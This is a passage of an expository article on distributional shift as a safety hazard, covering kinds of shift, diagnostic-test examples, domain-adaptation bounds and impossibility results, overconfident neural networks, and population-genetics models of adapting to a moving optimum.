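# Distributional shift as a safety hazard: failure on unfamiliar inputs with no time to adapt

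## What distributional shift is and when it becomes dangerous

Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions that shaped a system and the conditions in which it now has to work. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where engineers fit a model to past examples and then apply it to new ones. The idea also applies to an animal population whose habitat changes within a few generations, or to a pilot who has practised one set of emergencies and meets another. Habits that worked under the old conditions may not work under the new ones, and a good past record does not show whether they will.

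The training distribution is the range of situations that shaped a system, and how often each occurred. For an organism, this means its ancestral environment and its own past experience. The deployment distribution is the range of situations the system meets in use, and how often each occurs. Any difference between the two is a distributional shift, even if only the frequencies change, as when a hospital treats the same diseases as last year in different proportions. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly different notation to express this as $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the correct answer.

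The usual guarantees of machine learning assume that the training and deployment distributions are equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this assumption as a contract, and adds that very broad training does not remove the problem of the distributions differing. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, learn from many sources and often transfer better as a result, but users still need them to behave well on a mixture of inputs that does not exactly match the training mixture.

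An out-of-distribution input is absent from the training distribution or extremely rare in it. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines "extremely rare" as having a probability below some threshold $\varepsilon$ under the training data. The threshold has no natural value, so someone has to choose it.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the correct answer for each input, given by $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

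Label shift occurs when the frequencies of the correct answers change but each answer still produces the same kinds of input, so $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program trained to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the program flags 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same as they did in summer, but more patients have them. The true rate may well be above 5%, since a program fitted to a rare disease should tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy.

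Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. A driver who moves from the United States to Britain has to keep left on the same kind of two-lane road where they used to keep right.

Real changes mix the three kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to Britain as an example of covariate shift because the vehicles, weather and road layout differ, but there is also concept shift because the rule about which side to drive on changes. Label shift also changes $P(Y \mid X)$ when inputs are ambiguous. For example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, even though the illness causes the same cough as before. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift stops making sense when the training and deployment inputs do not overlap at all, because it compares the answers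 to the same input under both distributions, and no input occurs in both.

Sorting shifts by type matters because every correction depends on what stayed fixed. Lipton and colleagues note that adapting to a new distribution from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about what it shares with the old one.

### One diagnostic test in two populations

Suppose a test comes out positive for 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy people (its specificity). A specialist clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 20% are ill. The test comes out positive for 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of the 260 positive results, or 69%, are correct.

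A general practice then uses the same test on 1,000 people of whom 2% are ill. It catches 18 of the 20 and raises 98 false alarms among the other 980. Now 18 alarms out of 116 are true, about 16%. With $\pi$ for the share of people who are ill, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The test has not changed, and every kind of patient in the second group also appeared in the first. A doctor who learned in the clinic to treat every positive result as probably correct will now be wrong five times out of six.

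This kind of shift shows up in the overall alarm rate, which falls from 26% to 11.6%. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the practice can calculate the new prevalence from that rate as $\pi = (0.116 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.02$. This calculation needs no verified diagnoses from the new population, and Lipton and colleagues generalise it to any number of possible answers.

It does need sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating both as stable for all practical purposes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, are more cautious, because tests err most on people near the diagnostic cut-off and the number of such people varies between populations. In their hypothetical case, a doctor finds two published evaluations of the same test.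 One compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other studied the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and a 50% chance using the second's.

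The neural network in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, which detects the heart rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, shows the same instability on real recordings. It detected 58.3% of cases at 99.3% specificity in one collection, and 99.2% at 89.7% specificity in another. Pure label shift is therefore an idealisation, and the 16% above assumes that nothing else goes wrong.

### Cues, responses and time to adapt

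Animals face this problem when their environment changes and a once-useful response to a cue stops helping them. Sea turtle hatchlings emerge at night and crawl towards the brightest horizon, which on a dark beach is over the water. If there is a lit road behind the beach, the same response takes them inland. This is concept shift, because the cue is the same but the correct response to it has changed. Biologists reserve the term "evolutionary trap" for cases in which the animal prefers a worse option when a better one is available.

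Whether a broken link does lasting damage depends on how quickly something can repair it. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Way of adapting | What changes | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Inherited traits of a population | Many generations: days or weeks for microbes, centuries or more for large animals |
| Individual learning | One animal's or person's behaviour | Seconds to years, often over repeated trials |
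| Culture | What a group copies and teaches | Days to generations |
| Retraining | A model's parameters | Hours to months, including new data and checks |
| Adjustment within a single task | The current behaviour, as when a chatbot takes up a correction | Seconds to minutes |
| Human takeover | Who is in control | Seconds for an alert operator, longer for a distracted one |

Most of these ways of adapting have preconditions. Selection works only on a population that still has survivors, and an animal learns from a mistake only if it survives the mistake. Retraining usually requires correct answers from the new conditions, which hospitals, for example, often lack. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the scarcity of verified outcomes as an open problem for monitoring. When the environment keeps changing, the system lags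 behind it, and above a critical rate of change the lag grows too large for the population to survive.

### How the problem reached AI safety

Researchers studied distributional shift long before anyone treated it as a safety issue. Lipton and colleagues trace this work to econometricians of the 1970s, who had to draw conclusions about a population from non-random samples. For them and for later statisticians, the consequence of a shift was a wrong estimate.

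Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) put distributional shift on the AI safety agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed AI systems, and robustness to distributional shift was one of their five research problems. They wanted a model in new conditions to perform well often and to recognise when it performs badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second requirement made this a safety agenda, since they were worried about errors made with high confidence, such as a wrong diagnosis that no doctor reviews because the program reported no doubt.

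"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives some hypothetical examples, such as a cleaning robot that washes a pet with soap because it has never encountered one, and a control program that overloads a power grid because it wrongly estimates, with high confidence, that a region is short of electricity. It also describes a case from the researchers' own work, in which speech recognisers trained on clean recordings transcribed noisy speech badly but were often highly confident. Safety checks that depend on trained models can fail silently under the same shift, the paper adds.

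The 2016 paper described a problem and proposed experiments, but it did not measure how often such accidents happen. Liu and colleagues later complained that discussions of shift and safety have mostly relied on informal analogy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cite the paper and caution that research of this kind can establish particular ways that systems can fail, but not the probability of a catastrophe.

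### Four conditions for a hazard

A shift becomes a hazard when four conditions hold together:

1. The situation is unfamiliar, in itself or in how often it occurs.
2. The system's response to it is wrong.
3. Nobody notices: neither the system nor the people in charge of it.
4. Harm comes before correction.

Training that leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar may prevent failures from distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues mention that, in one co-author's experience, speech recognisers trained on many kinds of recording at once also coped better with new kinds.

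An unfamiliar situation is also harmless if the response happens to be right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test pictures of a standard image-classification task in steps. The network labelled 93.7% of the unaltered pictures correctly. At a brightness factor of two, the pictures already looked unlike the training data, but the network still labelled 80.4% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.2% at factor three and 37.9% at factor four.

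In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts from a program that predicts sepsis because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a changed mix of patients as a possible cause but does not prove it. The nurses' reports and the hospital's ability to switch the alerts off mattered more for the ward's safety than the cause did.

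Amodei and colleagues describe a quadcopter that tries out manoeuvres far above the ground, where a person or a backup controller has "ample time" to rescue it if something goes wrong. The same mistake two metres up would end in a crash because there would be no time to step in.

Noticing and correcting run on a single clock. If $t_n$ is the time until someone notices the error, $t_c$ the time needed to correct it and $t_h$ the time until harm, the danger lies in cases where

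$$t_n + t_c > t_h.$$

The left-hand side is the adaptation time. If nobody is watching a quadcopter, flying higher only delays the crash, and a pilot who spots the error at once still can't prevent it if there is no height left. Amodei and colleagues also point out that asking a human for help may not be possible when time is short.

The four conditions also tend to occur together. For example, the same noise can make a speech recogniser's transcript wrong and leave its confidence high, so that nothing warns of the error. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the risk.

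### Attacks, ordinary errors and distance

Guérin and colleagues distinguish deliberately crafted inputs from covariate shift by the malicious intent behind them. An attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail with high confidence. Because attackers search for a system's weakest point, a failure rate measured under natural shift, such as changes in weather or season, doesn't show what an attacker can achieve. Amodei and colleagues also treat attacks separately, leaving them to security research.

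Failures caused by distributional shift differ from errors that simply remain after training. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a road-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside the conditions the engineers designed the detector for. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. Another sign may appear in plenty of images and still go unlearned because of how the engineers tuned the training, so the detector can get that sign wrong without any shift.

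An input's distance from the training data is an unreliable measure of danger, because a model can get distant inputs right and close ones wrong. In the brightness experiment, the network recognised a cat in the most heavily altered picture but labelled an unaltered frog a ship. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications. For example, a picture of an eagle could never have come from a training set without eagles, yet people may reasonably expect a good answer to it. Both works propose judging an input by whether the model gets it right. This is a better measure, but an engineer can check it directly only where the correct answer is known.

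Concept shift is hard to detect because the correct answers change while the inputs can stay the same, so the distance from the training inputs can be zero. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a test on models that make predictions from tables of data. The experimenters left the inputs alone and permuted the correct answers. Accuracy collapsed, but a monitor that used only the inputs stayed at its baseline on every dataset except one, where the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs and the monitor detected that alteration. A monitor of this type cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs, however much harm the change causes.

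Several kinds of evidence bear on how often the four conditions occur together, but none covers all four. Mathematical results set limits on prediction outside the training data. Models of adaptation, tested on laboratory populations, address how fast adaptation can happen. Field studies of animals and studies of people show wrong responses, as do experiments that expose trained models, including agents and language models, to controlled shifts. Records from hospitals, forecasting and driving are the main evidence on whether anyone noticed in time. Arguments from human evolution extend the claim by analogy to advanced AI, and tests of safeguards help show whether a warning or a cautious fallback can prevent harm.

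## Mathematical limits on prediction outside the training data

Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients. Its new home also has a vase, and taking the shortest path to the coffee machine would knock the vase over. AI safety researchers use this example because the robot's training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is bad, harmless or even desirable. A scoring rule could penalise broken vases, ignore them or reward them, and all three versions would have produced the same scores in training.

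Engineers can add vases to the training kitchens, but the same problem then arises with the next unfamiliar object. With ten unfamiliar objects and three possible values for each, $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ scoring rules agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. If every rule were equally plausible, no learning method could do better than guessing on these objects. People find some rules more plausible than others because they know from other experience that vases cost money and owners dislike breakages. The mathematics of distributional shift is largely about how much of this extra knowledge a learner needs.

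### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. They call the training distribution and its correct answers the source domain, $S$, and the deployment distribution and its correct answers the target domain, $T$. For any classifier $h$ from the set $H$ that the learning method can choose from,

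$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of inputs that $h$ gets wrong in the source and target domains.
- $d(S,T)$ is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some share of the inputs, and this share may change from one domain to the other. Half the divergence is the largest such change for any pair.
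- $\lambda$ is the error of the best joint predictor. Each classifier in $H$ has a source error and a target error, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of the two.

If a classifier has a source error of 0.02, half the divergence is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the target error is at most $0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37$. The actual error may be much lower.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint predictor, $h^*$. Suppose $h^*$ is wrong on 2% of source inputs and 3% of target inputs, so $\lambda$ is 0.05. If $h$ is also wrong on 2% of source inputs, then $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on at most 4% of them. By the definition of the divergence, this disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher in the target domain, or 34%. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either it disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is also wrong, so $h$ is wrong on at most 34% + 3% = 37% of target inputs.

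Engineers can estimate the source error from labelled training data, and they need only unlabelled inputs from both domains to estimate the divergence. They train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues designed this measure because a finite sample is not enough to reliably estimate the more obvious one, which compares the two distributions on every possible set of inputs.

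Even so, the estimate can be poor. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the full theorem adds a correction of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $v$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For $v = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, ten thousand inputs from each domain leave a correction of 0.57, and a million leave 0.07. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so for them the bound is usually too loose to certify anything. Its value lies in showing which quantities matter.

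The third quantity, $\lambda$, cannot be measured without correct answers from the target domain, because its definition includes errors in that domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new one. If the new user agrees with the others about what spam is, $\lambda$ is small, but if the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marked as spam, it is large. The incoming emails could be the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled email can distinguish them. The 0.05 in the example is therefore an assumption, though it may be a good one for spam, since people mostly agree about what spam is.

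A popular family of methods tries to reduce the divergence by converting inputs into a form in which both domains look alike. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which such methods fully achieve their training objective and the target error is still arbitrarily bad. Suppose both domains contain half cats and half dogs, and the conversion gives training cats the same code as deployment dogs, and training dogs the same code as deployment cats. The divergence is then zero, but a classifier that makes no errors on the training domain gets every deployment input wrong. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ has risen to 1.

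### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, old examples remain valid and only their proportions are wrong. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. It multiplies the error on each training example by

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

so that a learner tries hardest on inputs that will be common in use. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting average as an unbiased estimate of the deployment error, meaning that it is correct on average over many possible training samples.

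An input with density 0.01 in training and 0.5 in deployment gets a weight of 50. If the inputs fall into two kinds, a training set of 1,000 examples contains about ten of this kind, and those ten carry half of the total weight. One wrong label among them shifts the estimated error by five percentage points. The weighted sample is about as informative as 40 examples collected in deployment.

Reweighting the training data cannot correct for inputs that had zero density in training, because there are no examples of them to reweight. If a system trained only on kitchens without vases, for example, it cannot learn what to do about a vase from any reweighting of those kitchens. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, state the requirement as an overlap assumption, under which any text that can appear in deployment must also have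 had some chance of appearing in training.

Reweighting can also make a classifier worse. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each classifier answers 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. In one version, the correct answer in training is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The best cutoff is 0.7, which is wrong only on the top tenth of the inputs.

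Now suppose all deployment inputs lie in that top tenth. Reweighting discards the rest of the training data and moves the cutoff to 1. This reduces the deployment error from 100% to zero if the correct answer there is still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if the correct answer has changed to 0. The learner has the same labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs in both cases, so it cannot determine whether to reweight.

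The bad case involves concept shift, and importance weighting relies on the assumption that there is none, so a defender of the method can fairly object to this example. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also prove results in which covariate shift holds throughout, and the objection does not apply to those.

### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the attempt to use labelled data from one domain (the source) to predict well in another (the target). In the impossibility theorems of 2010, a learner receives any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and may use any method. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues consider three assumptions that might guarantee success: covariate shift, a small divergence between the domains, and a small $\lambda$.

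Covariate shift and a small divergence between training and deployment inputs do not guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points lie on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all with the correct answer 0, and the even-numbered points are the deployment inputs. Any interval contains the same share of each set to within 0.1 percentage points, so the divergence for cutoff classifiers is tiny. Covariate shift holds whatever the correct deployment answers are, because no input occurs in both domains.

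The learner's data are the same whether the correct answer at the even points is 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. Any prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. The formal theorem is that for every learning method and sample size, some assignment of correct answers gives the method at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the deployment inputs.

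Covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough either. The proof places the odd and even points in the top tenth of the range in the cutoff example. Training inputs in this strip are odd points with the answer 1, and deployment inputs are even points whose answers are all 1 or all 0. In both cases, some cutoff does reasonably well on both domains, and narrowing the strip makes $\lambda$ arbitrarily small. The learner still cannot distinguish the two cases. This time the divergence is large, because deployment uses only a small part of the original range.

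The bound implies that a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together suffice. The covariate shift assumption then adds nothing, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues call it "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. This is awkward for applied work, which often relies on that assumption.

Both proofs use deployment inputs that never occur in training. Requiring the training and deployment distributions to overlap helps little when there are very many possible inputs, because each missing input can be given a training probability so small that a sample of realistic size will still not contain it. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are $2^{784}$ possibilities, or about $10^{236}$. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit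 as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new domain, which are often much cheaper to collect.

### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier that cannot be right everywhere could still be safe if its confidence fell wherever it had no training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of neural networks instead becomes highly confident on inputs far from that data.

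ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the network's score for each class changes at a constant rate in any given direction.

The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. Within that region every score changes at a constant rate, and if the rates differ, the leading class's lead keeps growing. The network's confidence depends only on the gaps between scores. If two classes have equal scores at some point and one then gains 0.2 on the other per unit of distance, the gap after 10 units is 2 and the confidence is 88%. By 50 units the gap is 10 and the confidence is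 above 99.99%, although the training data contained no examples near that point.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have exactly the same rates of change within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It holds in almost every direction, but only for inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

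Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they brought scaled noise images back into the valid range of pixel values, at least 98.7% of the images still produced a confidence above 95% for each of four datasets. Smoothed noise without scaling gave average confidences between 46% and 83%, so extreme overconfidence was easy to produce but was not the networks' usual response to noise.

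Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to reduce confidence, but the model still becomes overconfident on inputs farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues got better results by penalising confidence during training, both on noise and on the nearby variations of it that raised confidence most. The share of overconfident images fell to 3.4% or less in three of the datasets and to 50.2% in the fourth, but they could still reach 99.9% confidence by scaling the inputs far enough.

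The result depends on the type of network. A radial basis function network, an older design, adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores become nearly equal and a network with ten classes gives each about 10%. The theorem also does not cover the transformer networks behind today's chatbots, because their attention layers do not have constant rates of change within regions. Researchers have to test by experiment how well confidence tracks accuracy in such systems.

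### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

Engineers can also train a separate detector to flag unfamiliar inputs, but the detector usually has to learn from familiar inputs alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when such detection is learnable in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") sense. Roughly, a task is PAC learnable if, with enough examples, the learner very probably gets as close as one likes to the best result available to it. Fang finds a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. For some more practical settings, the paper gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for learnability.

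A small calculation shows why the unfamiliar inputs must be restricted in some way. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Unfamiliar inputs will all lie in one of two ranges, 8 to 10 or 10 to 12, and the detector's training data are the same in both cases. The detector's error is the average of the rate at which it flags familiar inputs and the rate at which it misses unfamiliar ones.

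| Detector | Error if unfamiliar inputs lie between 8 and 10 | Error if they lie between 10 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything above 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Flags everything above 10 | 50% | 0% |

The lowest possible error is 10% in the first case and zero in the second, and no single detector achieves both. The best compromise flags four fifths of the inputs between 8 and 10 and everything above 10, but its error can still be eight percentage points above the lowest possible. Collecting more examples of familiar inputs does not reduce this gap. The gap disappears if engineers know that unfamiliar inputs never resemble familiar ones, but that requires knowledge about inputs they have not seen.

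In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that the existing theory is too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the necessary size may differ from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard.

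The weaker standard has a practical drawback. Suppose familiar inputs come in $k$ equally common kinds, and a detector flags every kind it has not seen before. After 500 examples, it wrongly flags about 0.7% of familiar inputs if $k$ is 100, but 95% if $k$ is 10,000. Some number of examples is enough for any particular $k$, but an engineer who doesn't know $k$ can't tell in advance what that number is.

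### Do real environments share enough structure?

The impossibility proofs construct cases in which learning fails but do not show that such cases are common. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. Their example with odd and even points is especially artificial, because in many real tasks similar inputs have the same correct answer. A learner that assumes this can use the odd points to predict the even ones.

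The coffee robot example is harder to dismiss because the assumption that solved the problem of the odd and even points, that similar inputs should be treated alike, fails here. A picture of a counter with a vase differs from one without it in only a small patch of pixels, so a learner that treats similar pictures alike would reach straight through the vase, even though that small difference matters a lot to the owner.

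The theorems are good evidence that success outside the training data depends on some assumption about how the two domains are related, though they are poor evidence that failure is frequent. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues want this assumption to be mathematically precise, strong enough to yield a guarantee, and clear enough for an expert in the field to judge whether it holds. Their impression in 2010 was that very few assumptions in use met all three requirements.

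More recent work tries to allow for assumptions that are only partly true. Lin and colleagues start from the fact that a language model works with a numerical summary of a text. The summary may omit details that a human reader would notice, and it says nothing certain about who wrote the text or who labelled it. If these omitted variables differ between training and deployment, importance weighting on the summary alone gives a biased estimate of the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error. Lin and colleagues prove that the bias is at most

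$$\rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how poorly the summary predicts the loss, and $\nu$ measures how uneven the importance weights are. Engineers can estimate both from data. $C_Y$ measures how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss, $C_D$ measures how much they would improve the prediction of the weights, and $\rho$ measures how closely these two effects are related. In the earlier example with a weight of 50, $\nu$ is about 5. With $\sigma = 0.4$, $\rho = 0.5$, $C_Y = 0.2$ and $C_D = 0.3$, the bias is at most 0.06. Doubling both $C_Y$ and $C_D$ raises the limit to 0.24.

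Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for the last three quantities by comparing them with variables that engineers can observe, then training the model for the worst case in that range. In their experiments, this worked better in the new domain than standard reweighting. The method still assumes overlap, and someone has to judge how strong an unmeasured influence could be. Liu and colleagues describe a wider family of such methods, called distributionally robust optimisation, which minimise the worst error over a chosen set of possible distributions and so protect only against shifts inside that set.

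Correct answers from the new domain reduce the need for such judgements. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analyse a learner that minimises a mixture of the two errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the target error and $1-\alpha$ on the source error. The mixture differs from the true target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda\right).$$

With the figures from the first example, this is 0.35 when the learner uses source data alone and 0.07 when $\alpha$ is 0.8. A high $\alpha$ only makes sense with enough labelled target examples, since an error rate measured on a handful of them is unreliable. Collecting enough examples takes time, and in some tasks it also means making the mistakes that the labels are supposed to prevent, such as the robot breaking the vase to find out what it was worth.

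## Models of keeping up with a changing world, and laboratory tests of them

A new domain may keep changing while engineers collect correct answers from it, so even a system that never stops adapting can be permanently out of date. In the 1990s, population biologists calculated how far a population lags behind an environment that changes at a steady rate, and what rate drives it to extinction. Computer scientists have derived related limits for learning programs.

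### A population that follows a moving optimum

Great tits do best when they lay their eggs to fit the yearly peak in caterpillars, and a warming climate moves the best laying date. If it moves earlier, birds that tend to lay early leave more offspring, who inherit part of the tendency, so the population's average laying date moves earlier too. Lynch and Lande (1993) and Bürger and Lynch (1995) modelled this process for a single trait whose best value, the optimum, moves at a constant speed.

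The simplest version needs four numbers. It measures the trait in phenotypic standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance between an individual and the population's average.

- $k$ is the distance the optimum moves in each generation.
- $G$ is the genetic variance, the part of the variation in the trait that selection can pass on to the next generation. The total variance is 1 in these units, so $G = 0.4$ means that 40% of the variation is heritable.
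- $s$ is the strength of selection, which sets how steeply growth falls with distance from the optimum.
- $r$ is the maximum growth rate, which the population reaches when its average is exactly at the optimum.

If the average trails the optimum by a lag $L$, the population grows at the rate

$$r - \tfrac{s}{2}L^2.$$

Because the lag is squared, the penalty is slight when the lag is small and rises steeply as it grows. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* uses the same kind of penalty for each individual's distance from the optimum.

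The pull of selection on the trait is the slope of this curve, which is $sL$. In each generation, the average moves by the genetic variance times the slope, or $GsL$, while the optimum moves by $k$. At first the lag is small, the average moves by less than $k$, and the lag grows. A larger lag means a stronger pull, so the average speeds up until it moves exactly as fast as the optimum. Setting $GsL = k$ gives the steady lag:

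$$L = \frac{k}{sG}.$$

*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives an equivalent form of Lynch and Lande's result, with a width $V_S = 1/s$ in place of the strength of selection.

The population can persist only if its growth rate at this lag is not negative. Growth reaches zero at $L = \sqrt{2r/s}$, and putting this lag into $k = GsL$ gives the critical rate of change:

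$$k_{\text{crit}} = G\sqrt{2rs}.$$

With $G = 0.4$, $s = 0.05$ and $r = 0.1$, the largest lag the population can survive is 2 and the critical rate is 0.04 standard deviations per generation.

| Speed of the optimum | Steady lag | Growth rate per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 9.4% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | −5.6% |

At half the critical rate, the lag is half its maximum but reduces growth only a quarter as much as the maximum lag would. A population can therefore seem to cope easily with change at half the speed that would destroy it.

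The decline also starts late. If the optimum for a well-adapted population starts to move at a speed of 0.05, the lag takes about 80 generations to reach 2, and the population can grow until then. After 50 generations it would still be growing at almost 4% per generation, although it will eventually decline unless the optimum slows down.

In their review of such models, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain why extinction then usually comes quickly. A shrinking population loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution further, and it cannot catch up because the optimum keeps moving. They add that the decline usually starts because all members of the population, even the best adapted, are now badly suited to the environment, not because the population has run out of genetic variation.

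With realistic parameter values, the critical rate is around 0.1 standard deviations per generation or less, which Kopp and Matuszewski treat as a rule of thumb. Populations sometimes evolve faster for a while, but with heavy losses. They mention a drought among Darwin's finches in which average beak size rose by 0.66 standard deviations and 85% of the birds died.

### What the simple version leaves out

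The formula leaves out chance. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) points out that random births and deaths eventually wipe out any finite population, even in a constant environment. Extinction comes much sooner above the critical rate, but a population just below that rate isn't safe. Random swings in the optimum and genetic drift (random change in a small population's inherited traits) both lower the critical rate.

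Plasticity, an individual's ability to adjust its own trait to the conditions it meets, can raise the critical rate. Great tits, for example, adjust their laying date to the spring temperature. If such adjustments cover half of every shift, evolution has to cover only the other half, and the critical rate doubles. The benefit depends on a reliable cue, and Kopp and Matuszewski report a model in which strong responses to unreliable cues made extinction more likely.

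Genetic variance doesn't stay constant either. In simulations of large populations, with an effective size above 5,000, a moving optimum raised it up to fourfold because rare variants became common. A fourfold increase would raise the critical rate in the worked example from 0.04 to 0.16. Variance barely increased in populations of a few hundred, and Kopp and Matuszewski warn that the increase may come too late when the environment changes fast. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* adds that the size of the increase depends on the pattern of change a model assumes.

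Stronger selection helps only up to a point, even though $k_{\text{crit}}$ rises with $s$ in the formula, because increasing $s$ also lowers $r$. Individuals differ from the optimum even when the population average matches it, and stronger selection reduces their growth rate more. If a perfectly adapted individual has a growth rate of 0.125, the population's maximum growth rate is about $r = 0.125 - s/2$. The critical rate is then 0.02 at $s = 0.01$, 0.05 at $s = 0.125$, and 0.02 again at $s = 0.24$. Kopp and Matuszewski use the term "slippery slope" for what happens under very weak selection, when the population drifts a long way from the optimum before anything pulls it back.

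With a squared penalty, the pull toward the optimum always grows with the lag, but *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) describes recent models in which it may not. If the penalty curve flattens far from the optimum, the pull is weaker on a badly adapted population than on a slightly maladapted one. Beyond a tipping point, the lag then grows without limit.

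### A learner that follows noisy observations

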